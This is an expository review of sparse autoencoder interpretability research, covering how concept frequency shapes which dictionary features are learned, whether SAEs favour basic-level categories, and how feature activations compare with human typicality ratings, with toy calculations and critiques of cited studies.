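The number of live features in the largest dictionary is uncertain. A feature that fires only on a name occurring once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token sample. Some features that the team counted as dead may therefore respond to very rare concepts.

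### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need around a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of features were still dead, it would need nearly three billion in total.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law. In many collections, the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Suppose concepts follow this law and a dictionary with N live features covers the N most common concepts. The rarest concept it covers then has a frequency of C/N, where C is the frequency of the most common concept. A dictionary with ten times as many live features would cover concepts that are ten times rarer, as the team found. But the law doesn't explain why the threshold is almost exactly 1/N,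 which requires C to be close to 1.

Larger dictionaries would also need more training text. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. If that number were 1,000, an invented figure, learning a concept that appears once per billion tokens would take a trillion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that SAEs can do well on standard measures with much less data than researchers usually use, but that separate training runs agree on their features more reliably when they have more data. In Templeton and colleagues' tests, the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase both the number of features and the length of training, so longer training may account for some of the rarer concepts in large dictionaries.

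A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. The team points out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. A missing feature is therefore evidence about the dictionary's categories, but not necessarily about which concepts the network represents.

### What a feature is worth

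Frequency matters because SAE training minimizes an average over tokens. A feature's contribution to lowering the loss is roughly

value = how often it is needed × net loss it removes each time

The net loss removed is the reduction in reconstruction error minus any extra sparsity penalty. The example below uses invented frequencies and the dog and corgi directions from the discussion of absorption. The penalty strength is 0.1. The example assumes the dictionary already has a general dog feature when the features in the lower rows are added.

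| Possible feature | Occurrences per billion tokens | Net loss removed each time | Value per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50,000 | 0.9 | 45,000 |
| "Dog" at the start of a sentence | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Corgi | 500 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Otterhound (a rare breed) | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

A corgi appears once in 2 million tokens here. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, their smallest dictionary would probably have a dog feature but no corgi feature, and the other two would probably have both. The otterhound appears once in 200 million tokens and would probably have no feature in any of the three.

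A feature's value also depends on how much error it removes each time it is used. The feature for "dog" at the start of a sentence removes little, because the general dog feature already removes most of the error, but it is needed ten times as often as the corgi feature, so its total value is slightly higher. A dictionary could therefore split "dog" by context before splitting it by breed. Absorption narrows the gap because it reduces the sparsity penalty, which raises the corgi feature's value to about 480.

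Every mention of a corgi is also a mention of a dog, so a general category is at least as common as any specific one inside it. If frequency alone mattered, features would appear from the top of the taxonomy down, with animal first, then dog, then corgi. But a feature for a category as broad as "animal" might remove little error each time it is active if the network represents animals very differently from one another. Category utility involves a similar trade-off between how common a category is and how much it helps predict the properties of its members.

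Frequency may help a category get a feature, but it doesn't protect that feature from absorption. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to reduce splitting and absorption, compared frequency with absorption for the 26 first-letter features of Gemma 2 2B. Common letters had slightly more absorption, if there was any trend. The rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.041), but the ordinary correlation was 0.30 and not significant. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1.

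### Dividing a dictionary among properties

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this reasoning into a model of a whole dictionary. Each underlying property i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs. If the SAE gives it nᵢ features, the loss on those inputs is Lᵢ(nᵢ). The best dictionary of N features minimizes

total loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

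In the simplest case, every property is either present or absent. One feature for a property cuts the loss from 1 to λ, the sparsity penalty, and extra features for the same property don't reduce it further. The best dictionary therefore gives one feature to each of the N most common properties, so larger dictionaries add properties in order of frequency. This matches Templeton and colleagues' results.

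Continuous properties can change which categories get a feature. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, each feature covered its own arc, and more features meant shorter arcs. The loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of features. If a common property works like this, adding another feature for it may reduce the loss more than adding the first feature for a rare property.

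Suppose the loss on a continuous property falls as n^−0.05, where n is the number of features used for it. The team measured this rate on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. After n features, adding another reduces the loss by about 0.05 × n^−1.05 each time the property occurs. If the property occurs once in 1,000 tokens, it would get about 7,100 features before adding another reduced the total loss less than adding a feature for otterhounds. In one of the team's simulations, the most common property was continuous and all the others were either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million features had features for only 3 million properties.

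The model predicts when this becomes a serious problem. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common property is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each property falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary features devoted to it. The number of properties found then grows in proportion to the dictionary if α is smaller than β, but more slowly if α is larger. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, making the dictionary ten times as large yields only five times as many properties.

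Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real SAEs, but several things suggest that the problem may be limited:

- **Varying strength:** Real properties probably vary in how strongly they are present. When the team added this variation to their artificial data, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more features after about two for each dimension.
- **Few near-duplicates:** Features that divide up a continuous property finely should have almost parallel decoder directions. SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection had few such pairs. One of them had some features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but that neighbour was always dead.
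- **The frequency curve:** In two Gemma Scope SAEs, feature frequencies fell with rank at exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. The team takes this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative. Zipf's law corresponds to α = 0, so the problem arises only if frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law predicts.

An SAE trained on an image network had many near-parallel directions, although the team notes that these could be duplicates. The model also assumes that each feature represents only one property and that different properties lie at right angles. A corgi feature that also represents dog properties breaks the first assumption, so the model can't predict how a dictionary divides its features between a category and its subcategories.

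### Enough features, but still not found

In the simplest version of the model, a dictionary with one feature per property would find them all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known properties. The SAEs had 3,200 features and were set to use 20 at a time, matching the average number of properties present.

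| Frequencies of the properties | TopK SAE | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | recovered 99.9% | recovered almost none |
| From about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000 | recovered 43% | recovered 7–9% |

When frequencies varied, the SAEs recovered almost nothing but the most common properties, even though they had room for the rest. Training, and not just dictionary size, can therefore limit which features an SAE learns in practice. But rarity does not explain every failure, because three designs also failed when all properties were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active features leaves fewer other ways to rebuild the input.

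The Matryoshka SAE recovered a few more properties of medium frequency than the other designs but missed some of the most common ones. When properties differed in frequency, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an SAE could reconstruct the activations well without finding the rare properties.

### Changing the text

If frequency in the SAE's training text decides which concepts get features, adding text about a rare topic should produce more features for it. Anthropic tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, as its *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes. An SAE with 34 million features had few specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones were about materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. When Anthropic added artificial text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, more specific features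 appeared, such as one for text about modifying pathogens.

Because the network stayed the same, it must already have represented something that the first SAE left out. But Anthropic presents this as an informal, preliminary result and gives no counts of features before and after. Anthropic also made no comparison with an SAE that received the same amount of extra text on another topic.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested a similar idea more systematically. They made specialized SAEs by training ordinary ones further on text from a single field. For physics, they searched a general web collection for text similar to a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers, and found 13.9 million tokens. They compared an SAE trained further on this text with one trained further on the whole collection.

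To measure coverage, they listed the ten next tokens that each feature made most likely and checked how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens, which were often physics terms. Both SAEs started from the same dictionary of 16,384 features, so a larger dictionary can't explain the difference. However, a feature that makes a rare word more likely doesn't necessarily fire on every instance of the category the word names.

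Muhamed and colleagues also changed how training combines the losses on different inputs. Instead of a plain average, they used

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

For two inputs with losses of 1 and 3, the plain average is 2. The tilted loss is 2.43 when t = 1 and 2.93 when t = 10, so it approaches the larger loss as t grows. Reconstructing a rare input badly therefore raises the tilted loss a lot, even if that input adds little to the average. Tilting gave rare physics tokens a larger share of the coverage, but it also led to features that fired more widely. A rare breed might therefore share a broad feature with other things instead of getting its own.

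Specialized SAEs also helped reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. The classifier had been trained to tell professors from nurses only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. After the team removed gender-related features, accuracy on the group it classified worst was 76.0% with ordinary SAEs and 88.5% with specialized ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, nearly closing the gap.

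### Frequency of what?

These experiments make it likely that frequency affects which features an SAE learns. But "frequency" can mean several things, some of which are closely tied to human category levels and typicality.

First, the network and the SAE each have their own training data. Templeton and colleagues used very similar text for both and acknowledge that they can't tell which one matters. Results from Anthropic and from Muhamed and colleagues show that the SAE's text matters when the network is fixed. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that the network's text matters too. It examined whether models represent facts, such as the link between a country and its capital, in a simple linear form. They consistently did once the paired words had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training data of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times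 for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The study covers facts and not categories, but if a network has no usable direction for a rare breed, extra SAE training on that breed can't recover one.

Second, a word can be much rarer than the concept it stands for. Templeton and colleagues' search would miss "corgis", and it counted the verb "lead" as the metal. Some of their country features also responded to text that described the country without naming it. The difference in frequency between word and concept is probably largest for general categories. A story about a dog called Rex is about an animal throughout, but may never use the word "animal". The team avoided some of these problems by choosing unambiguous names, but that choice makes their threshold a poor guide to categories such as "animal" or "furniture".

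Third, people write more often about basic-level categories and typical members. Because people nearly always say "dog" when they see a corgi, the word "dog" should appear in text far more often than "corgi". A dictionary with a feature for "dog" but none for "corgi" would then seem to favour the basic level, even if training responded only to frequency. Typical members have a similar advantage, since people rate things as more typical of a category when they often encounter them as members of it. But Rosch and colleagues found that basic names aren't always more common than superordinate ones in written English.

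Artificial data can have the same problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a test set of 16,384 known properties, many arranged in trees. They assigned frequencies from the top of the trees down, so the most general properties are also the most common. If an SAE did better on general properties, the cause could be their frequency, their generality or both.

### Separating the explanations

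To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change one kind of frequency while holding the others fixed. It can't simply make the concepts "dog" and "corgi" equally common, because every corgi is a dog. The two would be equally common only if the text mentioned no other dogs, and then nothing in the text would distinguish the two categories.

A better design would compare different families. In the invented example, dogs appear 50,000 times per billion tokens. Suppose steak knives, a subordinate category, appear 500 times. Removing 99% of the passages about dogs would make dogs as rare as steak knives. If dogs were still more likely to have a feature, their frequency in the SAE's text could not be the reason. The full experiment might run as follows:

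1. Choose a small network with public training data, so that researchers can count how often it saw each concept.
2. Mark every passage that concerns a concept, whether or not it contains the name, and collect human ratings of typicality and category level.
3. Train SAEs of the same size for the same number of tokens on the original text and on resampled versions. In some versions, basic and subordinate categories from different families should be equally common. In others, typical and atypical members of one category should be.
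4. In a separate set of texts, replace some names with descriptions, so that a word becomes rarer but its concept does not.
5. Retrain the network itself on resampled text, then train its SAEs on the original text.
6. For each concept, test whether some feature fires on most of its passages and on few others. Repeat every run with several random starting points.

If features change with the resampled text in the third step, the SAE's data is the cause. If rare concepts gain features only in the fifth step, the network's data matters more. An advantage for dogs or robins that remained after all the changes would suggest a cause other than frequency, such as the clusters of shared attributes that Rosch and colleagues described.

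Anthropic's test and the specialized SAEs both cover part of the third step, since they change the SAE's training text but not the network. Neither compares categories at different levels or typical members with atypical ones. Both also add text on a whole topic, which makes both the topic's general and specific concepts more common.

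## Do dictionaries favour the basic level?

No published study appears to have scored SAE features against human norms for the basic level. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) list seven requirements for feature hierarchies in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, but none concerns a preferred level. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the names that some models give to pictures and from a calculation of which categories a small dictionary would learn.

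### Naming 28,250 pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and text as input and answer in words. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two of them, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, prefer basic-level names in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*. The pictures came from Ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images in 565 categories. Ecoset's makers chose categories with common, concrete names, and the study treated all of them as basic.

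The team took 50 images from each category and asked each model to "describe the main subject in this image in minimal words". An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's name. In a second round, each model first had to name an expert who deals with the object and claim to be that kind of expert. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Images and prompt | Llama: answers with the basic name | Molmo: answers with the basic name |
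|---|---|---|
| All images, plain prompt | 60.3% | 52.3% |
| Biological categories, plain prompt | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Other categories, plain prompt | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| All images, expert prompt | 54.4% | 49.2% |
| Biological categories, expert prompt | 60.0% | 48.9% |
| Other categories, expert prompt | 51.3% | 49.4% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models share the human preference for the basic level. The models used basic names less often for non-biological things and when they answered as experts, and Sawyer and colleagues interpret both differences as subtler human patterns.

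The statistical evidence is weaker than the study claims. For Llama, the study reports z values (differences measured in standard errors) of 38 for the gap between biological and other categories and 77 for the effect of the expert prompt. Calculated from the counts, these are about 7 and 14. For Molmo, the study reports 30 and 17, but the counts give about 4.4 and 7.3. The corrected values would still be far too large to be due to chance if every image were an independent trial. But a model probably gives similar answers to many of the 50 images in a category, so even these values are likely to be too high. Under the expert prompt, Molmo's gap between biological and other categories disappears, although the study reports a z value of 9 for it.

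The study also counts a model as showing the preference if it uses basic names more than 50% of the time, on the grounds that the basic name should be the most frequent. But with three levels, a name could be the most frequent with just over a third of the answers. Rosch's students, who had a somewhat different task, used basic names more than 98% of the time.

### What a missing word means

A more fundamental problem is that the study matches words, so it counts "sports car" as a basic name because it contains "car". It treats any answer without the category's name as a name at another level, whether it is more general, more specific, a synonym or wrong. The drop under the expert prompt therefore doesn't show that the models moved to more specific names, as Tanaka and Taylor's experts did. Both prompts also had the same 30-token limit, and the claim to be an expert used some of those tokens.

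Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, checked how well word matching tracks taxonomic closeness, using pairs of labels from two large taxonomies. Whether one label contained the other was almost unrelated to how close the two were (the rank correlations were 0.09 or lower). They propose placing the answer in the taxonomy and comparing its path from the root with the path to the correct label:

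precision = categories on both paths ÷ categories on the answer's path

recall = categories on both paths ÷ categories on the correct label's path

If the correct label is "dog", the answer "corgi" has perfect recall but imperfect precision, "animal" has perfect precision but imperfect recall, and "cat" is imperfect on both. Repeating the naming study with these scores could distinguish answers that are more specific than the label from those that are more general and those that are wrong.

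A model may also use a general name because it can't produce a specific one. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on pictures of living things. Their average accuracy fell from 72.5% for the phylum, a very broad group, to 12.3% for the scientific name. They could often pick the right common name from four options, but averaged 3.9% when they had to supply it themselves. Rosch's students, by contrast, said "dog" even though they nearly always knew the other names.

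Even a well-designed naming study can't show whether an SAE has basic-level features. Suppose an SAE has a feature for corgis and a feature for poodles, but none for dogs in general. If both features make "dog" the most likely next word, the model will call every corgi and poodle a dog, as people usually do. Models also learn from text in which people use basic names, so they can copy this habit whatever categories they use internally.

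### A dictionary for eight objects

The toy world used earlier to explain category utility can show which level an SAE would learn without the influence of names. Each of its eight objects has two superordinate attributes, five basic ones and one unique to it. If each attribute is a unit vector orthogonal to the others, and each object is the sum of its eight attribute vectors, then every object has a squared length of 8. A TopK SAE with k = 1 must reconstruct each object from a single feature.

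The best direction for a group of objects here is their average. The average of the two dogs has their seven shared attributes at full strength and the two unshared ones at half strength, so its squared length is 7 + 2 × ¼ = 7.5. The feature reconstructs the same amount of each dog's squared length. The average of the four animals has two attributes at full strength, ten at half and four at a quarter, so its squared length is 2 + 2.5 + 0.25 = 4.75.

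| Features in the dictionary | What they stand for | Squared length rebuilt | Gain for each added feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | animal, vehicle | 59% | 29.7 points |
| 4 | dog, cat, car, bus | 94% | 17.2 points |
| 8 | the eight objects | 100% | 1.6 points |

Below the basic level, an extra feature is worth only an eleventh of what it was worth one level up. But the level the SAE learns depends on the size of its dictionary, so it doesn't necessarily stop at dogs and cats. With two features it learns animals and vehicles, and with eight it does best by learning all eight objects.

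This is an illustration, not a finding about real SAEs, and the steep drop follows from the number of attributes at each level. If each superordinate category has *a* attributes, each basic one *b* and each subordinate one *s*, the gains are in the ratio (4*a* + 2*b* + *s*) : (2*b* + *s*) : *s*. The attribute counts that Rosch and colleagues reported give 14.8 : 14.8 : 0.8 for furniture and 30.5 : 26.5 : 5.1 for vehicles. So there is still a drop below the basic level when the counts come from attributes that people list, but it is only about fivefold for vehicles. A network may also represent different attributes.

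Allowing only one active feature is also a severe restriction. Real SAEs often use dozens at once, and in Peng and colleagues' tests the largest dictionaries were best at recovering both general and specific categories. In the toy world, allowing a second active feature would not restore the general level. The "dog" and "cat" directions already include the animal attributes, so adding "animal" would not improve the reconstruction. Unlike this dictionary, people keep "animal" and "corgi" available even though they prefer "dog".

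### Paying for categories

Category utility does peak at "dog" in the same toy world, and the reason is easy to find because the two calculations are nearly the same:

category utility = (squared length rebuilt per object − 2.375) ÷ number of categories at that level

The constant is the squared length of the average of all eight objects. It represents what a person could guess without knowing the category. For "dog", the formula gives (7.5 − 2.375) ÷ 4 = 1.28, as before. Dividing by the number of categories creates the peak, because a level with twice as many categories needs twice the total gain to get the same score.

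An SAE's loss has no such division. It may penalize active features, but it doesn't penalize the number of features in the dictionary. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes the basic level as the best balance between informativeness and cognitive economy, and the loss leaves out one part of that economy, the number of categories. A penalty for each feature would restore the balance. Over all eight objects, each feature at the basic level adds 11 units of squared length and each one below it adds 1, so with any penalty between 1 and 11 the best dictionary has exactly four features. A researcher who stops enlarging a dictionary once the returns diminish imposes a penalty of this kind, but the preference for the basic level then comes partly from the researcher.

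A preference for the basic level could also arise earlier, in the network that the SAE describes. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses simple networks that learn which attributes objects have. They learn a distinction sooner if it has a larger singular value, a measure of how much of the variation in the data lies along it. Depending on how the objects resemble one another, this can give the advantage to basic-level or subordinate distinctions. In the toy world, the squared singular values are 19 for animals against vehicles, 11 for dogs against cats and 1 for corgis against poodles, so such a network would learn the most general distinction first, ahead of the basic-level and subordinate ones.

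### Experts and specialized dictionaries

Experts use specific categories almost as readily as basic ones within their own field. The toy SAE similarly learns more specific features when its inputs are narrower. A dictionary of four features trained on all eight objects learns dog, cat, car and bus. When trained only on the animals, it learns corgi, poodle, Siamese and Persian, with no new attributes. Category utility, however, still peaks at "dog" when only the animals are present.

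The nearest real parallel is an SAE trained on one domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using one layer of each of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variation in the activations than general SAEs of the same sizes from the Gemma Scope collection. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. The features the paper lists from a general SAE respond to things like the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of "get".

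This fits the idea that a narrower domain leaves room for more specific categories, but the team did not measure the features' taxonomic level. The team's medical examples also include broad features, such as one for negation, and a feature that depends on spelling and fires on "prolapse" of both the heart valve and the uterus. A human expert has also learned new attributes, whereas the Gemma models stayed the same and only the dictionary used to describe them changed.

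Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, also specialized the network, training an image classifier to tell 70 families of aircraft apart and then an SAE with 8,192 features on its activations. Most of the features the paper describes respond to parts, such as cockpits, cabin windows and the fairings under the wings. A few respond to parts of a single family, including one that fires on the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. But the classifier was trained on family labels, which may have determined the category level of the features in advance. The SAE also worked on small patches of each image, which favours parts over whole aircraft, and there was no general SAE for comparison.

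### Testing for a preferred level

A direct test needs pictures with known category levels. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) offers a starting point with its hand-picked list of 308 basic categories among the 1,860 nodes of the taxonomy behind ImageNet, a large image collection. These categories lie at various depths in the taxonomy, so a feature's depth can't be used to measure its level. Existing studies measure depth. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, features in larger groups were somewhat deeper in the tree of species, though depth did not increase at every step.

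Human data should cover all three levels. Researchers could ask people to name the test pictures, which would catch exceptions such as penguins. For similarity, they could use the 4.7 million human judgements collected for THINGS, a set of 1,854 pictured objects in 27 broad categories. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) describes these judgements, in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. Norms for specific categories are scarcer, but *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) collected some in Italian by asking people to produce them.

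The network should be trained on images without captions, so that human naming habits can't explain the result. DINOv2 is suitable, and Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) have already trained SAEs on it in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. Some of the SAE features match whole groups of ImageNet classes, such as whales, warships and woodwind instruments, which are not all at the same level.

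Researchers would then train SAEs of many sizes with the same L0. The smallest would have fewer features than there are superordinate categories, and the largest would have many more than there are subordinate categories. For every category, they would choose the best-matching feature on half of the pictures and measure its precision and recall on the other half. If size alone determines the level, the best-recovered level should shift steadily from superordinate to subordinate as dictionaries grow. If SAEs favour the basic level, basic categories should remain the best recovered over a wide range of sizes.

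An SAE might still recover basic categories better than broader or narrower ones only because their members form tight, well-separated clusters in the network's activations. To check this, researchers could compare each basic category with an unnamed group of pictures that is equally large, tight and separate. If the SAE recovers both equally well, the advantage comes from the clustering, and whether people name the group makes no further difference.

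Testing for the expert shift requires a separate run in which SAEs of the same sizes are trained only on data about dogs. Breeds should then get features in smaller dictionaries than before. Precision and recall need to be measured separately throughout, because absorption can stop a "dog" feature from firing on corgis, and the resulting fall in recall could be mistaken for a shift to the breed level.

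## Do feature activations follow human typicality?

People agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. To test whether an SAE's features follow the same order, a researcher could measure how strongly a bird feature fires on each kind of bird. A cruder measure records only whether the feature fires at all. A third measure, which doesn't need a bird feature, counts how many of the features active on "robin" are also active on "bird".

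These measures can rank words differently. Suppose a bird feature has an activation of 4 on "robin", 1 on "penguin" and 0 on "kiwi". "Robin" ranks first by activation strength, but ties with "penguin" if we count only whether the feature fires. "Robin" might also share fewer active features with "bird" than "penguin" does, because the bird feature is only one of dozens active on each word.

### From predictions to representations

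Earlier studies tested language models' predictions rather than their features. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave models the start of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and recorded the probability of "bird" as the next word. Across the 565 items in Rosch's 1975 ratings, these probabilities correlated with typicality at 0.24 to 0.41, depending on the model. A baseline that only counts sequences of up to five words did worst, but it came close to several of the neural networks, so common phrases may explain much of the agreement.

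*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 50 variants of each model, each made by randomly switching off some of the model's units. The correlations mostly remained but were weaker overall than in the original models. In categories whose members were common in the training text, typicality explained at most about 20% of the variation in the category's probability.

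Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied the models' internal representations instead. They combined Rosch's 1973 and 1975 ratings with those of McCloskey and Glucksberg, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models, including BERT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and two older methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, that assign each word a fixed list of numbers. For most models, they examined both the static embedding, which represents a word before the network processes its context, and the activations in later layers.

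They first grouped the items by similarity, using as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored how well the groups matched those categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The average score, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. The paper also gives an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but that figure doesn't fit its detailed results, where no static score for the listed language models exceeds 0.29 and many are below 0.05.

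The models did much worse on typicality. The team correlated the human ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category. The table gives the results for static embeddings from some of the models.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder (trained to match captions to pictures) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
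| BERT large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Typicality correlations were usually even lower in the layers that separated categories best, falling to between 0.06 and 0.15 for the CLIP encoder. A layer can apparently separate birds from furniture without placing typical birds, such as robins, nearer the centre of the bird category.

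Two details of the paper make these numbers harder to interpret. According to the text, the team compared each item with the category's name, but according to the table captions, they compared it with the centre of a cluster. The captions also describe human scores that rise as items become less typical. On that scale, a positive correlation would mean disagreement, but the paper treats it as agreement throughout, so the team presumably reversed the scale.

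### Scoring compression

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently a set of categories summarizes its items. Their score adds a cost for detail to a cost for inaccuracy:

L = I(X;C) + β × D

I(X;C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |c| log₂|c|, summed over all categories c

|X| is the number of items and |c| is the number in category c. I(X;C) is the number of bits that the category reveals about which item it is, so finer categories cost more. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β sets how much that distance matters. A lower L is better.

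The toy world of eight animals and vehicles shows how the score works, with β = 1:

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0 | 5.63 | 5.63 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Dogs, cats, cars and buses | 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Eight separate objects | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

Here L is lowest at the basic level when β is between about 0.39 and 2. Unlike an SAE's loss, L includes a penalty for finer categories.

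With β also set to 1, groups derived from the models had a lower L than the human categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less compact categories because these support flexible reasoning. But the team formed the models' groups with k-means, which is designed to make D small. The human norms contain no coordinates, so the distances within human categories presumably come from the models' embeddings too. People didn't form their categories to be compact in those embeddings, so we should expect the human categories to have a higher L, whatever people's reasons for grouping things as they do.

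### Counting shared features

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with SAEs. They put each word into the sentence "This is a {word}." and listed every feature that fired on the word. Their similarity score for two words is the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = features active on both words ÷ features active on at least one of them

Suppose "bird" activates 50 features, "robin" activates 60, and they share 20. Together they activate 90 distinct features, so their overlap is 20 ÷ 90, or 0.22. This score counts a barely active feature as much as the strongest one. It also depends on how the model splits words into tokens. If "penguin" were two tokens, the features from both would count, and the total might be 110. If 20 of those were shared with "bird", the overlap would be only 20 ÷ 140, or 0.14.

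Bolik and colleagues tested 35 SAEs, each with about 16,000 to 262,000 features, on eight language models. They first checked whether words from the same human category activate similar sets of features. The table shows the highest AMI in any layer for each model's ordinary activations, compared by cosine similarity, and for its best SAE.

| Model | Ordinary activations | Feature sets from the best SAE |
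|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Feature sets recover the categories to some extent, but usually no better than the activations they describe. Only four of the 35 SAEs did better, all from the least sparse group. The table makes the Gemma SAEs look better than they typically were, because it shows only the best of the six for each model. For static embeddings, the team found AMI scores of 0.06 to 0.12, much closer to Shani and colleagues' detailed results than to their stated average of 0.45.

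The team ranked each category's members by their overlap with the category name and compared that ranking with human typicality rankings. The correlations were close to zero for most categories across models, layers and SAE types. Crime was the main exception in the static embeddings, with a strong negative correlation in many models and a strong positive one in Llama 3.1 8B. The crime results may be due to chance, because some of the norms average only six items per category, and a rank correlation over six items has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

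The overlap scores still often ranked members similarly from one layer to another and correlated strongly with cosine similarity in the same layer, so they were not just noise. The SAE seems to preserve much of the network's own similarity structure. That structure doesn't match human typicality well, so even an SAE that described the network perfectly could fail this test.

### A yellow shovel

The overlap score is based on the assumption that a word's features work like a list of attributes. If so, adding a compatible adjective should add features and keep the old ones, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and recording which features still fired on the noun.

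Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features disappeared. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and losses were greater in later layers. On artificial data with independent properties, however, large enough SAEs mostly kept the features for one property when another was present.

Several things could cause the losses:

- The limit on active features in a TopK SAE could force some out, but SAEs without a fixed limit lost features as well.
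- A specific feature could absorb a general one. The Gemma SAEs used a Matryoshka design meant to reduce absorption, yet they had similar losses. This is suggestive but not a controlled comparison, since the other SAEs described different networks.
- The added content could interfere with existing features. When the team added random feature directions to the activations, some features did disappear, but the pattern across layers and models didn't match the losses from real adjectives.

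Many of the lost features had probably been marginal. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of those that had fired in an earlier layer were now close to their firing threshold on the noun, but in Mistral 7B nearly all such features were well below zero.

This instability makes the typicality result harder to interpret. If one adjective can remove a large share of a noun's features, the overlap between "robin" and "bird" in a single sentence may reflect that sentence as much as it reflects robins. A fairer test of the SAE would average over many sentences and give strong activations more weight.

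### Learning from the odd one out

Sparse codes can match human typicality. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) learned a sparse code directly from about 1.45 million human judgements on 1,854 kinds of object. For each judgement, a person saw photographs of three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and chose the one least like the other two.

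Each object i has a list of values x, none below zero, and the similarity of two objects is

S(i, j) = Σ x(i, f) × x(j, f), summed over all dimensions f

The probability that people keep i and j together is e^S(i, j) divided by the sum of e^S over all three pairs. Training raises the probability of the observed choices and penalizes the sum of the values, much as a ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on its activations. The final model had 49 dimensions, of which the typical object used 14. Some dimensions stood for categories such as animals, others for materials or colours.

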